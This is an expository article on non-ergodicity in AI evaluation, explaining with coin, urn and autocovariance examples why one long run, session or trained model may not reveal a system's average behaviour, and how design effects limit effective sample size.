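# Non-ergodicity in AI evaluation: when one run, session or seed does not show how a system behaves on average

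## What one run can and cannot tell about a random system

A random process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all the histories that could have happened. In a non-ergodic process, a single history, however long, can settle on a steady average that differs from the average across histories. This matters for evaluating AI systems because evaluators often have long histories but few of them, drawn from one trained model, a handful of agents, or a single service whose log has millions of entries. Averaging over these histories may not show how the system behaves in general.

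### Runs and averages

*An Introduction to Statistical Signal Processing* (Gray and Davisson, 2004) defines a random process as a mathematical model of something that evolves in time in a way the observer cannot predict. A die rolled once a minute can be modelled this way. A *run*, also called a realisation or a trajectory, is one complete sequence of outcomes, such as 4, 1, 6, 6, 2 and so on for as long as the rolling continues. The *ensemble* is every sequence the die could have produced, each weighted by its probability. Nobody sees the whole ensemble, but a hall full of people rolling identical dice gives a fair picture of it.

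The *time average* is the mean over the steps of one run, such as repeated rolls of one die. The *ensemble average*, or expected value, is the mean over all possible runs at a single moment. For a fair die, both come to 3.5 over many rolls, and people are so used to this that they rarely notice there are two quantities. The textbook chapter *Stationary Stochastic Processes* compares one die rolled 100 times with 100 dice rolled once each, and the statistics match.

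A process is *stationary* when its joint statistics do not change if the starting time shifts. Rolls 1 to 10 of the die have the same probabilities as rolls 1,001 to 1,010, including those of patterns such as two sixes in a row. A die whose corners wear down is not stationary. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* gives another example of a non-stationary process, a language that new words enter at particular times.

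A stationary process is *ergodic* when almost every run has the ensemble average as its long-run time average. ("Almost every" means that the exceptions have total probability zero, like a fair die that shows six for ever.) *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) gives the intuition: any run has the same statistical properties as any other. If $X_t$ is the outcome at step $t$, the condition is

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}X_t = E[X_t].$$

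The left side describes one run and the right side all runs at one step. Strictly, the same must hold for every quantity with a finite mean computable from the sequence, such as the frequency of two sixes in a row.

### Two coins

A bag holds two coins, one fair and one with two heads. Somebody draws a coin at random and tosses that same coin forever. Heads counts as 1 and tails as 0.

The chance of heads on every toss is $\frac12\cdot\frac12+\frac12\cdot 1=\frac34$, so the ensemble average is always 3/4. The process is also strictly stationary, because the probability of any pattern of heads and tails is the average of its probabilities under the two coins, and neither coin changes with time.

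Yet no run settles at 3/4, because runs with the fair coin settle at 1/2 and runs with the two-headed coin stay at 1. The choice of coin is a *fixed quantity*: it is picked at random once per run, it stays constant from then on, and the person reading the results may never see it. Gray and Davisson describe a similar pair of coins, with a switch that was set at random at the beginning of time and then soldered shut.

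Suppose an observer has the fair coin, does not know about the bag, and wants to estimate the ensemble average. After 1,000 tosses the observer has about 500 heads. The usual standard error is $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/1000}\approx0.016$, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.47 to 0.53. The true ensemble average is nearly sixteen standard errors from the estimate. After 100,000 tosses the interval narrows to about 0.497 to 0.503, but it is still centered on the wrong value. An observer with the other coin gets 1,000 heads in 1,000 tosses. That estimate is also wrong, yet its estimated standard error is zero and its interval has no width.

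The arithmetic is correct, but the formula assumes that the tosses are independent draws around the mean the observer wants to estimate. If the coin is known, the tosses are independent, but they vary around that coin's own mean. Across the ensemble, they are not independent. Two heads in a row have probability $(\frac14+1)/2=\frac58$, whereas independence would give $(\frac34)^2=\frac9{16}$. The difference is just as large for two tosses a million steps apart, because the same coin produced both.

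If 1,000 people instead each draw a coin from their own bag and toss it once, their pooled average lands near 3/4, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.72 to 0.78. This time the interval correctly reflects the uncertainty about the average across coins.

A single long run does give an unbiased estimate of the mean. As the textbook section *Ergodicity* points out, whenever the mean is constant, the expected value of the time average equals that mean, even for a finite stretch of data. But that expected value is an average over many observers. Here half of them report about 1/2 and the other half report 1, so an observer who has to act on one report will not have a figure close to the mean of about 3/4.

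No analysis of the single run can recover the 3/4. Suppose the bag had held nine fair coins and one two-headed coin, making the ensemble average 0.55. A run of the fair coin has the same probabilities whichever bag it came from, so it cannot show whether the average is 0.75 or 0.55. The observer can learn which coin was drawn (twenty heads in a row leave little doubt), but can learn the mix of coins in the bag only from other runs or outside knowledge.

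The extreme case is an instrument that jams at a random reading when switched on. Its reading is $X(t)=A$, where $A$ is random but constant in time. The process is stationary, because the distribution of the reading is the same at every moment, and the time average converges at once to $A$. If $A$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, one instrument might read 1.3 for ever. A million readings from it would all be 1.3 and would carry no more information about that distribution than the first. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* describes a linguistic version, a source that picks one string with some probability and then repeats it endlessly. The expected share of that string is its probability, but its share within any run is 1 or 0. No learner could acquire the language from such a source, because the learner would only ever see one string.

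### What exactly fails

In these examples the time average converges, but not to the ensemble average, because its limit depends on the run. For the two coins, the limit is a random variable that equals 1/2 or 1 with equal probability.

Published definitions are often broader than this. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) calls a process non-ergodic if the limit of the time average does not exist, or if it exists but differs from the expected value. For a stationary process with a finite mean, the main theorem in the next section shows that the limit exists. A stable running average, which evaluators naturally look for before they trust a number, is therefore no evidence of ergodicity, since the two-coin process produces one every time without being ergodic.

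Gray and Davisson remark that engineering texts often describe ergodicity incorrectly. Their rigorous definition concerns sets of runs whose membership does not depend on when one starts the clock. A process is ergodic if every such set has probability 0 or 1. The runs whose long-run share of heads is 1/2 form such a set, and for the two coins it has probability 1/2, so the process is not ergodic. Chance determines at the start whether a run belongs to this set, and continuing the run does not change that.

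A single run can still help predict how that same run will continue. McDonald and Shalizi (2011), in *Rademacher Complexity of Stationary Sequences*, conclude that a forecaster who will only ever see one run from a stationary source loses nothing by assuming the source is ergodic. For example, someone who holds the fair coin and wants to bet on its next toss should use 1/2, not the average of 3/4 across coins. Non-ergodicity becomes relevant only with several independent runs, because a figure from one run may not hold for another.

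Some of the AI literature also applies the word to processes that are not stationary. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that can take a slow, safe route or a quick route through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance per trip that someone destroys it. The expected score on the first trip is about 89 points for the quick route and 80 for the slow one, but a robot that always takes the quick route will almost surely end up destroyed and earn nothing more. The expected score on the first trip is therefore misleading, because all the robots on the quick route have the same long-run average, zero. In the coin example, by contrast, the long-run average differs from run to run. The quick route even meets a looser standard that the paper calls asymptotic ergodicity, which compares the time average with the ensemble average at late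 steps, since the expected score per trip also falls to zero as fewer robots survive.

### Steps, runs and ensembles in AI systems

To apply these ideas to an AI system, an evaluator has to decide what counts as a step and what counts as a run, since the system alone does not determine either.

At the smallest scale, a step is a token, the word or word fragment that a language model reads and writes. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) treats a sequence of tokens as one run and describes text scraped from the internet as non-ergodic. A passage from a Harry Potter book repeatedly mentions Mr. Dursley, a passage from *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* repeatedly mentions Mr. Wonka, and neither has the name frequencies of the internet as a whole. The fixed quantity in each run is the book. At a larger scale, *On Randomness in Agentic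 Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines a run of a coding agent as a series of interaction steps. In each step, the model writes a response and the environment returns a result. In a chat, the natural step is a turn and the natural run is a session. In a live service, the step may be a request.

If an agent writes notes to a file and reads them back the next morning, ten days of sessions are all part of one run, because the first day's notes can affect every later session. Opening a new chat window then does not start a new run. Deleting the file might, provided nothing else carries over. At the largest scale, the run is the model's training and everything the model does afterward, and the fixed quantity is the set of weights that this particular training produced.

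The same data can therefore be a sample of many runs for one question and a single run for another. Suppose a company logs 10,000 requests to a coding assistant, 50 from each of 200 users. The assistant uses one trained model and keeps a separate memory for each user.

| Question about the failure rate | What counts as a run | Runs in the log |
|---|---|---|
| How often will the assistant fail one particular existing user? | That user's history | 1, with 50 steps |
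| How often will it fail new users of the same kind? | One user's history | 200 |
| How often would a model fail if the company trained it again with a new random seed? | One training run and all its use | 1, with 10,000 steps |

One run is enough for the existing user if conditions stay the same, because the question is about that run. For new users, the log holds 200 observations of whatever differs between users, far fewer than 10,000. For the retrained model, it holds only one observation, and another million requests would not add more.

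Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment has the same structure. For each combination of model, settings and scaffold (the program that gives the model its tools), they collected ten attempts at each of 500 software tasks. Those 5,000 attempts count as many runs for measuring how reliably that combination solves those tasks, but as only one run for studying the training recipe, because every attempt used the same weights.

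The choice of ensemble also applies to test questions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) build explicit statistical models for benchmark results in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to the news site ExecutiveGov, their framework separates "benchmark accuracy", performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance across a broader population of similar questions. If a score is reported without its ensemble, readers have to guess which of the two it estimates.

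Some systems may have no lasting fixed quantity at the scale of interest. *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* (2025) maps how an agent built on the model GPT-5 nano moved among 645 words. The agent could get from any of 630 of those words to any other of the 630. These included all four starting words, and the remaining 15 words accounted for less than 0.01% of the moves. On that map, the long-run frequencies do not depend on the starting word. This conclusion assumes that the agent carries forward nothing but the current word. A map of pooled tosses from the two coins would be just as well connected, with moves from heads to tails and back, but it would not show which coin was being tossed.

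### Kinds of evidence

This section begins with proofs, which show what must happen if certain assumptions hold and how large the error can be. They cannot show that a given product meets those assumptions. Experiments on artificial processes come closer to practice. The researcher builds the source, so they know the right answer and can check a trained model or an estimate against it, but real systems may not resemble the artificial source.

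The most direct way to study variation in a real system is to run it again from the start. Researchers can repeat an agent run under fixed settings to measure how widely the outcomes vary, but most such runs end after one task and so provide little information about long-run averages. Repeating the training exposes differences that can't be found by testing one model, but it is expensive, so the number of runs is usually small. Researchers can also follow conversations and long-lived agents step by step to see whether an early difference fades or persists during the period they observe. Deployment logs, the stored records of requests, replies and actions in real use, have the scale and the real causes that laboratory studies lack. But a live service is seldom restarted under the same conditions, so a log can contain an enormous number of steps from very few runs.

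## Proofs about a quantity fixed for the whole run

A run of the fair coin settles at 1/2, although the average across coins is 3/4. Around 1930, mathematicians proved that the time average of any stationary process settles at a limit, and that this limit can differ from the ensemble average only if something stays fixed for the whole run. A few lines of algebra then give the likely size of the error and the number of independent observations equivalent to one long run.

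### What a time average converges to

Statistical physicists had assumed that the average of a quantity over one system's history equals its average over all the system's possible states. The problem of justifying this assumption was about sixty years old when John von Neumann and George Birkhoff each proved an ergodic theorem. *Ergodic theorem, ergodic theory, and statistical mechanics* recounts that their proofs appeared almost together, in 1931 and 1932.

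Birkhoff's theorem covers every stationary process with a finite mean. For almost every run,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}X_t\;\longrightarrow\;E[X_1\mid\mathcal I]\qquad\text{as } n\to\infty.$$

Here $\mathcal I$ is the collection of *invariant events*, the events that a shift in time leaves unchanged. If a run belongs to such an event, it still does after its first step is deleted. Dębowski's *Information Theory and Statistics* lists examples for sequences of zeros and ones: every outcome is 1, 1 occurs infinitely often, or the running average tends to a particular number. "The first outcome is 1" is not invariant, because the second outcome may be 0.

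The right side of the formula is a conditional expectation. In the easiest case, the invariant events split the ensemble into separate groups of runs, each with positive probability. *Laws of Large Numbers and Stochastic Processes* then defines the conditional expectation for a run as the average of $X_1$ over all the runs in its group. This value is the same for every run in a group but can differ between groups. When there are too many groups for this definition, the conditional expectation can still be described if the variance is finite. Among all quantities that stay constant along each run, it is the one that predicts $X_1$ with the smallest mean squared error.

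In the two-coin example, one group contains the runs whose long-run share of heads is 1/2, and the other contains the runs that are all heads. The conditional expectation is therefore 1/2 for runs in the first group and 1 for runs in the second.

The conditional expectation equals the expected value $E[X_1]$ when every invariant event has probability 0 or 1. A single group then contains almost all the runs, so averaging within that group is the same as averaging over all runs. This condition on invariant events is the rigorous definition of an ergodic process from the previous section, and Dębowski states that it is equivalent to the definition based on time averages.

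A random draw at the start of a run breaks ergodicity only if a shift in time leaves the drawn quantity unchanged. *Laws of Large Numbers and Stochastic Processes* describes a system that switches between two states at every step, so a run is either 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on or 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, with equal probability. Shifting either run by one step gives the other, so no invariant event separates them, and both average 1/2. The process is ergodic even though the first state determines the rest of the run. If each state instead leads back to itself, the run is constant, and its average equals the ensemble average only if one of the states has probability 1.

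### Every stationary process is a mixture of ergodic ones

Von Neumann also proved, in 1932, that one can build any stationary process out of ergodic ones. Valadier (2001), in *What Differentiates Stationary Stochastic Processes from Ergodic Ones*, describes the result as a draw in two stages. Chance first picks an ergodic process, and that process then generates the run. If there are countably many ergodic processes $Q_1, Q_2, \dots$ to pick from, with probabilities $w_1, w_2, \dots$, then any event $A$ has probability

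$$P(A)=\sum_j w_j\,Q_j(A).$$

The $Q_j$ are the *ergodic components* of the process. When there are uncountably many of them, as with the instrument that jams at a random reading, an integral replaces the sum. Later proofs by Choquet, by Kryloff and Bogoliouboff, and by Dynkin use different methods, and all need only mild technical conditions on the set of possible outcomes.

For a stationary process, a fixed quantity is therefore the only possible cause of non-ergodicity, since the label $j$ of the component is itself a fixed quantity. The label need not correspond to anything as tangible as a coin.

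Carnegie Mellon University's *Decomposition of Stationary Processes into Ergodic Components* uses Birkhoff's theorem to prove that the components do not overlap. If two ergodic processes differ, some pattern of outcomes has a different probability under each, say 0.2 under the first and 0.3 under the second. The pattern's long-run frequency is then 0.2 in almost every run of the first process and 0.3 in almost every run of the second, and no run can have both frequencies. It also follows that an ergodic process is never a mixture of two different stationary processes, so it cannot be split any further.

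Some processes hide their components better than the coins do. Arvanitis (2018), in *An Imprecise Introduction to Stochastic Processes*, adds a fixed quantity to fresh noise, $x_t=z+\varepsilon_t$. The fixed part $z$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the noise $\varepsilon_t$ is an independent draw between −1 and 1 at every step. To show that the process is not ergodic, Arvanitis considers the event that $x_t$ never rises above −1. This event is invariant. It happens whenever $z$ is −2 or less, so its probability is above zero, and it cannot happen when $z$ is positive, so its probability is at most 1/2. An ergodic process has no such event. (The exact probability is about 2.3%, because when $z$ is above −2 the noise sooner or later pushes $x_t$ over the line.)

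The two-coin example is a case of a more general result. A sequence is *exchangeable* if the order of its outcomes carries no information, so that any rearrangement of a finite stretch has the same probability as the original. Valadier notes that Hewitt and Savage, continuing work by de Finetti, found that each component of an exchangeable process consists of independent draws from a single distribution. If the only outcomes are success and failure, each component is a biased coin. An evaluator who believes that the order of requests in an endless log is irrelevant is therefore already modelling the log as repeated tosses of one coin drawn from a bag, though this doesn't settle how many kinds of coin the bag holds.

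### A criterion based on autocovariance

Ergodicity concerns every quantity that one could compute from a run, while an evaluator often cares about a single mean. For the mean there is a simpler condition. It uses the *autocovariance* $\gamma(k)$, the covariance between outcomes that lie $k$ steps apart:

$$\gamma(k)=E\big[(X_t-\mu)(X_{t+k}-\mu)\big],\qquad \mu=E[X_t].$$

The condition requires only that the mean and autocovariances stay the same over time. Dvořák (2025) proves in *Stochastic Processes 2* that every stationary process with finite variance meets this condition.

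Stanford University's *Stationary Random Processes* derives it by expanding a square. The time average $\bar X_n$ has expected value $\mu$, so it converges to $\mu$ in mean square exactly when its variance tends to zero. In discrete steps that variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X_n)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\gamma(s-t)=\frac{1}{n}\Big[\gamma(0)+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\Big(1-\frac{k}{n}\Big)\gamma(k)\Big].$$

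This tends to zero if and only if the plain average of the autocovariances does:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma(k)\;\longrightarrow\;0.$$

Carnegie Mellon University's *Spectral Analysis and L2 Ergodicity* proves the same criterion in continuous time by a different route. Its proof also shows that the averaged autocovariance always has a limit, which equals the *between-run variance*, the variance of the runs' long-run averages. The criterion therefore measures the size of any failure of ergodicity as well as detecting it.

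A fixed quantity violates the criterion because its contribution to the covariance does not shrink to zero as observations get further apart. For the two coins, the covariance between any two tosses is $\frac58-\frac9{16}=\frac1{16}$, so the average covariance tends to 1/16. The coins' long-run averages, 1/2 and 1, each differ from their mean of 3/4 by 1/4, so their variance is also 1/16.

The textbook section *Ergodicity* states that the time average converges to the mean if $\gamma(k)$ tends to zero. Its glossary lists this decay as a requirement, which is too strong. In the process that alternates between 0 and 1, $\gamma(k)$ switches between +1/4 and −1/4 forever, but the average of $\gamma(k)$ tends to zero and every run averages 1/2.

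A process can also pass the test without being ergodic. Suppose the bag holds a fair coin and a device that alternates heads and tails, starting at random. Every run averages 1/2, so the process passes. But two heads in a row occur a quarter of the time with the coin and never with the device. If heads stands for a failed request, one run is enough to estimate the failure rate, but it can give a badly wrong estimate of how often two failures occur in a row.

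### How many observations one run is worth

The simplest model with a fixed quantity is the one Arvanitis uses, with a general mean:

$$X_t=\theta+\varepsilon_t.$$

The value of $\theta$ is drawn at random once per run, with variance $\sigma_b^2$. The noise $\varepsilon_t$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2$, and is independent across steps and independent of $\theta$. So $\sigma_b^2$ is the between-run variance, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the *within-run variance*, the variance of single steps around their own run's long-run average.

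The average of the first $n$ steps is $\bar X_n=\theta+\bar\varepsilon_n$. Averaging $n$ independent noise terms divides their variance by $n$, but it does nothing to $\theta$, which is the same in every term. Therefore

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X_n)=\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{n}.$$

With $K$ independent runs of $n$ steps each, the overall average is a mean of $K$ independent run averages, so the whole expression shrinks by a factor of $K$:

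$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X_{K,n})=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{Kn}.$$

More steps reduce only the second term, while more runs reduce both.

The relative size of the two variances decides how much this matters. The *intraclass correlation* is the between-run share of the total:

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}.$$

It is also the correlation between any two steps of the same run, since $\theta$ is all they have in common. Now compare one run of $n$ steps with $n$ steps taken from $n$ different runs, which are independent and whose average has variance $(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2)/n$. The ratio of the two variances is the *design effect*:

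$$\frac{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2/n}{(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2)/n}=n\rho+(1-\rho)=1+(n-1)\rho.$$

Dividing the number of steps by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would estimate the mean equally well:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}=\frac{1}{\rho+(1-\rho)/n}\;\le\;\frac1\rho.$$

The inequality holds because $(1-\rho)/n$ is never negative. As $n$ grows, that term approaches zero and the effective sample size approaches $1/\rho$ but never exceeds it. For $K$ runs, the upper limit is $K/\rho$.

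The coins fit this model, except that the noise depends on $\theta$, because the two-headed coin has none. The algebra still works, since it needs only noise that averages zero for each coin and is independent from toss to toss once the coin is known. The fair coin has within-run variance 1/4 and the two-headed coin has 0, so the average is $\sigma_w^2=1/8$. With $\sigma_b^2=1/16$, this gives $\rho=\frac{1/16}{3/16}=\frac13$, so tossing one coin forever estimates the average across coins only as precisely as three independent tosses would.

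| Tosses of one coin | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 34 | 2.94 |
| 1,000 | 334 | 2.994 |

Tossing the same coin more than about ten times adds little. A total of 100 tosses gives a standard error of 0.25 with one coin, 0.087 with ten coins tossed ten times each, and 0.043 with 100 coins tossed once each.

Even correlations much smaller than 1/3 can make the usual standard error far too small over long runs. Suppose an assistant fails on 10% of requests overall, and the long-run failure rate varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The total variance of a 0-or-1 outcome is $p(1-p)$, here $0.1\times0.9=0.09$. The between-run variance is $0.03^2=0.0009$, so $\rho=0.0009/0.09=0.01$, and a single run of any length estimates the overall failure rate no more precisely than 100 independent requests. After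 a million requests the design effect is about 10,000, and the usual standard error is too small by a factor of 100. The limit is 100 requests because even an endless run, which would give its own failure rate exactly, provides only one draw from a distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that is also the standard error from 100 independent requests.

The same log can have several effective sample sizes, because $\rho$ depends on the question the log is used to answer. The log from the previous section has 50 requests from each of 200 users of one trained model. Suppose that $\rho$ is 0.01 whether requests are grouped by user or by training run. For estimating the failure rate among new users, the design effect is $1+49\times0.01=1.49$, so the 10,000 requests are equivalent to about 6,700 independent ones. For estimating the failure rate of a retrained model, the whole log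 counts as one run, so the same requests are equivalent to only about 99.

Correlation that fades with time imposes no such ceiling. The Carnegie Mellon notes on spectral analysis define an *integral time scale* $\tau$ as the total area under the absolute autocovariance, divided by the variance. They prove that the average over a run of duration $T$ has variance at most $2\tau/T$ times that of a single observation. With a time scale of 50 minutes, the average over a 10,000-minute run is at least as precise as the average of 100 independent observations, and a run twice as long is equivalent to at least 200. When a quantity is fixed for the whole run, the area is infinite, so the bound places no limit on the variance.

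### Why no test on one run can reveal the other components

All these formulas depend on $\sigma_b^2$, which cannot be estimated from a single run. The variance of the steps in one run estimates only $\sigma_w^2$. The autocovariance criterion does not help, because estimating $\gamma(k)$ from one run requires subtracting that run's own average. For the fair coin, the estimate tends to 0 at every lag of one step or more, whereas the true value across the ensemble is 1/16. Comparing the first half of the run with the second also fails, because both halves share the same coin.

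A more ingenious test would not do better. Let a test be any rule that takes a run and either raises an alarm, meaning that other components exist, or stays silent. To be of use it must rarely raise an alarm when there is only one component. So suppose that for every ergodic process the probability of a false alarm is at most $\alpha$. Now apply the test to a mixture with components $Q_j$ and weights $w_j$. Given its component, the run is an ordinary run of an ergodic process, so the test raises an alarm with probability at most $\alpha$, whichever component it was. Averaging over the components gives

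$$P(\text{alarm})=\sum_j w_j\,Q_j(\text{alarm})\;\le\;\sum_j w_j\,\alpha=\alpha.$$

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore detects a non-ergodic process at most 5% of the time. Ignoring the run and raising an alarm at random 5% of the time would work just as well. The argument holds for runs of any length, including infinite ones.

Valadier illustrates the point with a system that moves between two states. From state 1 it stays with probability 1/4 and moves to state 2 with probability 3/4. From state 2 it is equally likely to stay or move to state 1. A long run spends two fifths of its time in state 1 and three fifths in state 2, and an observer can estimate these numbers as precisely as they like. The observer still cannot tell whether these two states are the whole process or whether other runs move among states that this one will never enter.

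A long run can identify its own component. The Carnegie Mellon notes on decomposition prove that, for two known ergodic processes, there are tests whose error rates both tend to zero as the run grows. With countably many components, an observer who knows them all will eventually settle on the right one. The difficulty is learning the list of components and their weights. *Laws of Large Numbers and Stochastic Processes* calls the law of a single component "all that can ever be learned" from the data. The data contain no information about the weights, so a Bayesian has to supply them as a prior.

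A Bayesian does get a little information about the weights from a single run, but only one draw's worth. Suppose somebody thinks the bag is equally likely to hold only fair coins or to be half two-headed coins. The first tail proves that this coin is fair. Drawing a fair coin was certain with the first bag and had an even chance with the second, so the odds move to two to one in favour of the all-fair bag, and they stay there however many tosses follow. In general, a long enough run from a component with weight $w$ multiplies the odds of "all runs are like this one", against the mixture, by $1/w$, which is always more than 1. Any evidence from a single run therefore favours ergodicity, even when the process is not ergodic.

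Valadier, like McDonald and Shalizi, argues that assuming ergodicity does no harm if only one run will ever exist. He imagines the weather of each year as one step of a stationary process. The Earth might have had two moons or a different speed of rotation, but nobody forecasting the weather on this Earth needs to average over those possibilities. This reasoning does not apply to an evaluator who certifies a product for new users or a retrained model.

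### What outside knowledge can add

The proof covers only tests that have a low false-alarm rate for *every* ergodic process. A test can do better if other evidence rules out some of those processes in advance. For example, if the owner of the bag guarantees that heads come up 3/4 of the time across all coins, then 1,000 tosses with about 500 heads are strong evidence of a mixture, because an ergodic process with that mean would have settled near 750 heads.

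Knowing how a system was built or supplied can reveal a fixed quantity directly. Dębowski's example of a non-ergodic process has a variable $Z$ that selects one of two sources at the outset. Someone who reads the program can find $Z$, which cannot be found from the output alone. Valadier's practical example is the concrete used in building. The sizes and shapes of its stones keep the same statistics as long as the stones come from the same origin, which may change when the builders start a new project. A builder who knows where the stones come from therefore knows that measurements from one site might not apply to the next, which measurements at the first site alone could not show.

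Comparing runs gives the most direct evidence of whether a process is ergodic. If the process is stationary and two long runs settle at averages that differ by far more than their within-run noise can explain, it is not ergodic. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because $K$ independent runs all miss a component with weight $w$ with probability $(1-w)^K$. Ten runs miss a component with a weight of 10% about 35% of the time.

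Knowing the mechanism of a process sometimes makes it possible to prove that it has only one component. If the next state of a stationary process depends only on the current one, Dębowski's conditions imply ergodicity as long as no two separate sets of states each trap the process forever. Arvanitis gives a case with continuous values, $x_t=b\,x_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$, where the noise is stationary and ergodic and $b$ lies strictly between −1 and 1. Each step multiplies the starting value's influence by $b$, so that influence shrinks towards zero, and the only stationary solution is ergodic.

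These proofs depend on an accurate description of the mechanism, and the earlier map of an agent's moves among words had the same weakness. An analyst cannot fully check the assumption of stationarity from one run either. Dvořák shows a simulated sequence with a clear periodic component. An analyst can treat the cycle as a mean that changes over time, which makes the process non-stationary, or as part of the autocovariance around a constant mean of zero. Dvořák calls this a modelling choice, because someone who observes only one run does not know the theoretical properties of the underlying process.

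## Proofs about runs that fix their own course or forget slowly

In the two-coin example, somebody picks the coin before the first toss. A run can also settle at its own average without such a choice, provided each outcome makes similar outcomes more likely later. Even when all runs share one long-run average, they may approach it so slowly that a log of practical length looks like one from a run with its own fixed quantity.

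### Pólya's urn

An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, returns it with a new ball of the same colour, and repeats this forever. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, notes that George Pólya introduced this scheme to model, among other things, infectious disease, where each case makes the next more likely.

The chance of drawing red, red and then blue is $\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdot\frac14=\frac1{12}$. The chance of red, blue and then red is $\frac12\cdot\frac13\cdot\frac24$, which is also 1/12. The denominators do not depend on the colours, because the urn gains one ball per draw, and the numerators are the same numbers in a different order. Any particular sequence of $n$ draws with $k$ reds therefore has probability

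$$\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}.$$

There are $n!/(k!(n-k)!)$ such sequences, so the probability of exactly $k$ reds is $1/(n+1)$ for every $k$ from 0 to $n$. After 100 draws, a total of 3 reds is as likely as a total of 50. As the draws continue, the share of red converges in almost every run, and its limit is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across runs. Pemantle remarks that people who don't work in probability often need a long explanation before they accept this random limit, and that economists who rediscovered it call it "lock-in".

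The first two draws are both red with probability $\frac12\cdot\frac23=\frac13$. Subtracting $\frac12\cdot\frac12$ gives a covariance of 1/12, and dividing by the variance of one draw, 1/4, gives a correlation of 1/3. Since order does not affect the probabilities, the first and millionth draws also have a correlation of 1/3. This equals the ρ of the two coins, so an endless run of the urn also estimates the average across runs only as well as three independent draws would.

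Most of the uncertainty about a run disappears early. Before the first draw, the long-run share of red has a standard deviation of 0.29. If 8 of the first 10 draws are red, the share has an expected value of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.12. After 100 draws, the standard deviation is at most 0.05. The effect is weaker when the urn starts with more balls. With $r$ red and $s$ blue balls, the correlation between any two draws is $1/(r+s+1)$, so an urn that starts with 50 of each has a correlation of about 0.01.

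### The same statistics as a hidden bias

The colours drawn from the urn are exchangeable, since only the number of reds affects a sequence's probability. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti covers every endless exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones. As Fernández and Fernández (2021), in *Some arithmetic properties of Pólya's urn*, state it, exactly one probability distribution $\nu$ on the interval from 0 to 1 satisfies

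$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int_0^1\theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\nu(\theta)$$

for every sequence, where $k$ is the number of ones. The right side describes somebody who draws a bias $\theta$ from $\nu$ once and then tosses a coin with that bias forever. The theorem adds that the share of ones converges, that its limit has the distribution $\nu$, and that the outcomes are independent once the limit is known.

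For the urn, $\nu$ is the uniform distribution, because $\int_0^1\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\theta$ equals the probability above. The draws therefore have the same law as tosses of a coin whose bias was drawn uniformly at the start. The sequence of colours is stationary but not ergodic, and its ergodic components are sequences of coin tosses with a fixed bias. Yet two urns that will settle at 0.2 and at 0.9 are identical before the first draw.

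No amount of data from undisturbed runs can show whether an urn or a coin produced it, but an intervention can. After eight reds in a row, the urn holds nine red balls and one blue, so the next draw is red with probability 0.9. After eight heads in a row, an observer would also give the coin a 0.9 chance of another head. If somebody now resets the urn to one ball of each colour, the chance of red falls to 0.5, whereas erasing the record of the tosses does not change the coin's bias.

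A word that is rare across a collection of texts may occur many times in one document. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) describes a standard model of this pattern that draws a set of word probabilities once per document. This model gives the same distribution of texts as an urn with many colours, one for each word, in which each use of a word makes its next use more likely.

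### Systems that read their own past output

A language model adds each token it generates to its context and reads that context before choosing the next one. Suppose a predictor assumes that a sequence of zeros and ones comes from a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything. After $k$ ones in $n$ outcomes, the correct probability of another one is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

This is the share of red balls in Pólya's urn after $k$ red draws out of $n$. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) treats the urn as a rule for prediction. The rule works well on outside data. But if the predictor samples from its own predictions and appends the results to its data, it updates on its own random choices as if they were evidence about a coin, although there is no coin, and each run develops its own bias.

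Franchini points out that the ideal predictor in a published model of in-context learning follows this rule exactly. How closely a trained network follows it has to be measured. If a network followed it, examples in the prompt would act like extra balls at the start. With 49 examples of each outcome, the correlation between later outputs would be about 0.01 instead of 1/3.

So when a system reads what it wrote earlier, long-run averages may differ between runs with identical weights, prompts and settings. The same applies to an agent that keeps notes. An evaluator may have to delete or edit the notes to find out whether a persistent habit comes from them or from something fixed in the set-up, because more logs of undisturbed runs might never show which.

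But feedback alone doesn't make a process non-ergodic. In Friedman's urn, each draw also adds some balls of the colour not drawn. Pemantle gives the case of 1,000 new balls of the drawn colour and 1 of the other, where the share of red tends to 1/2 in almost every run. With $N$ balls in the urn, the expected distance from 1/2 shrinks in proportion to $N^{-2/1001}$, so halving it takes about $10^{150}$ times as many balls. Over a human lifetime, each urn would appear to keep its own share of red.

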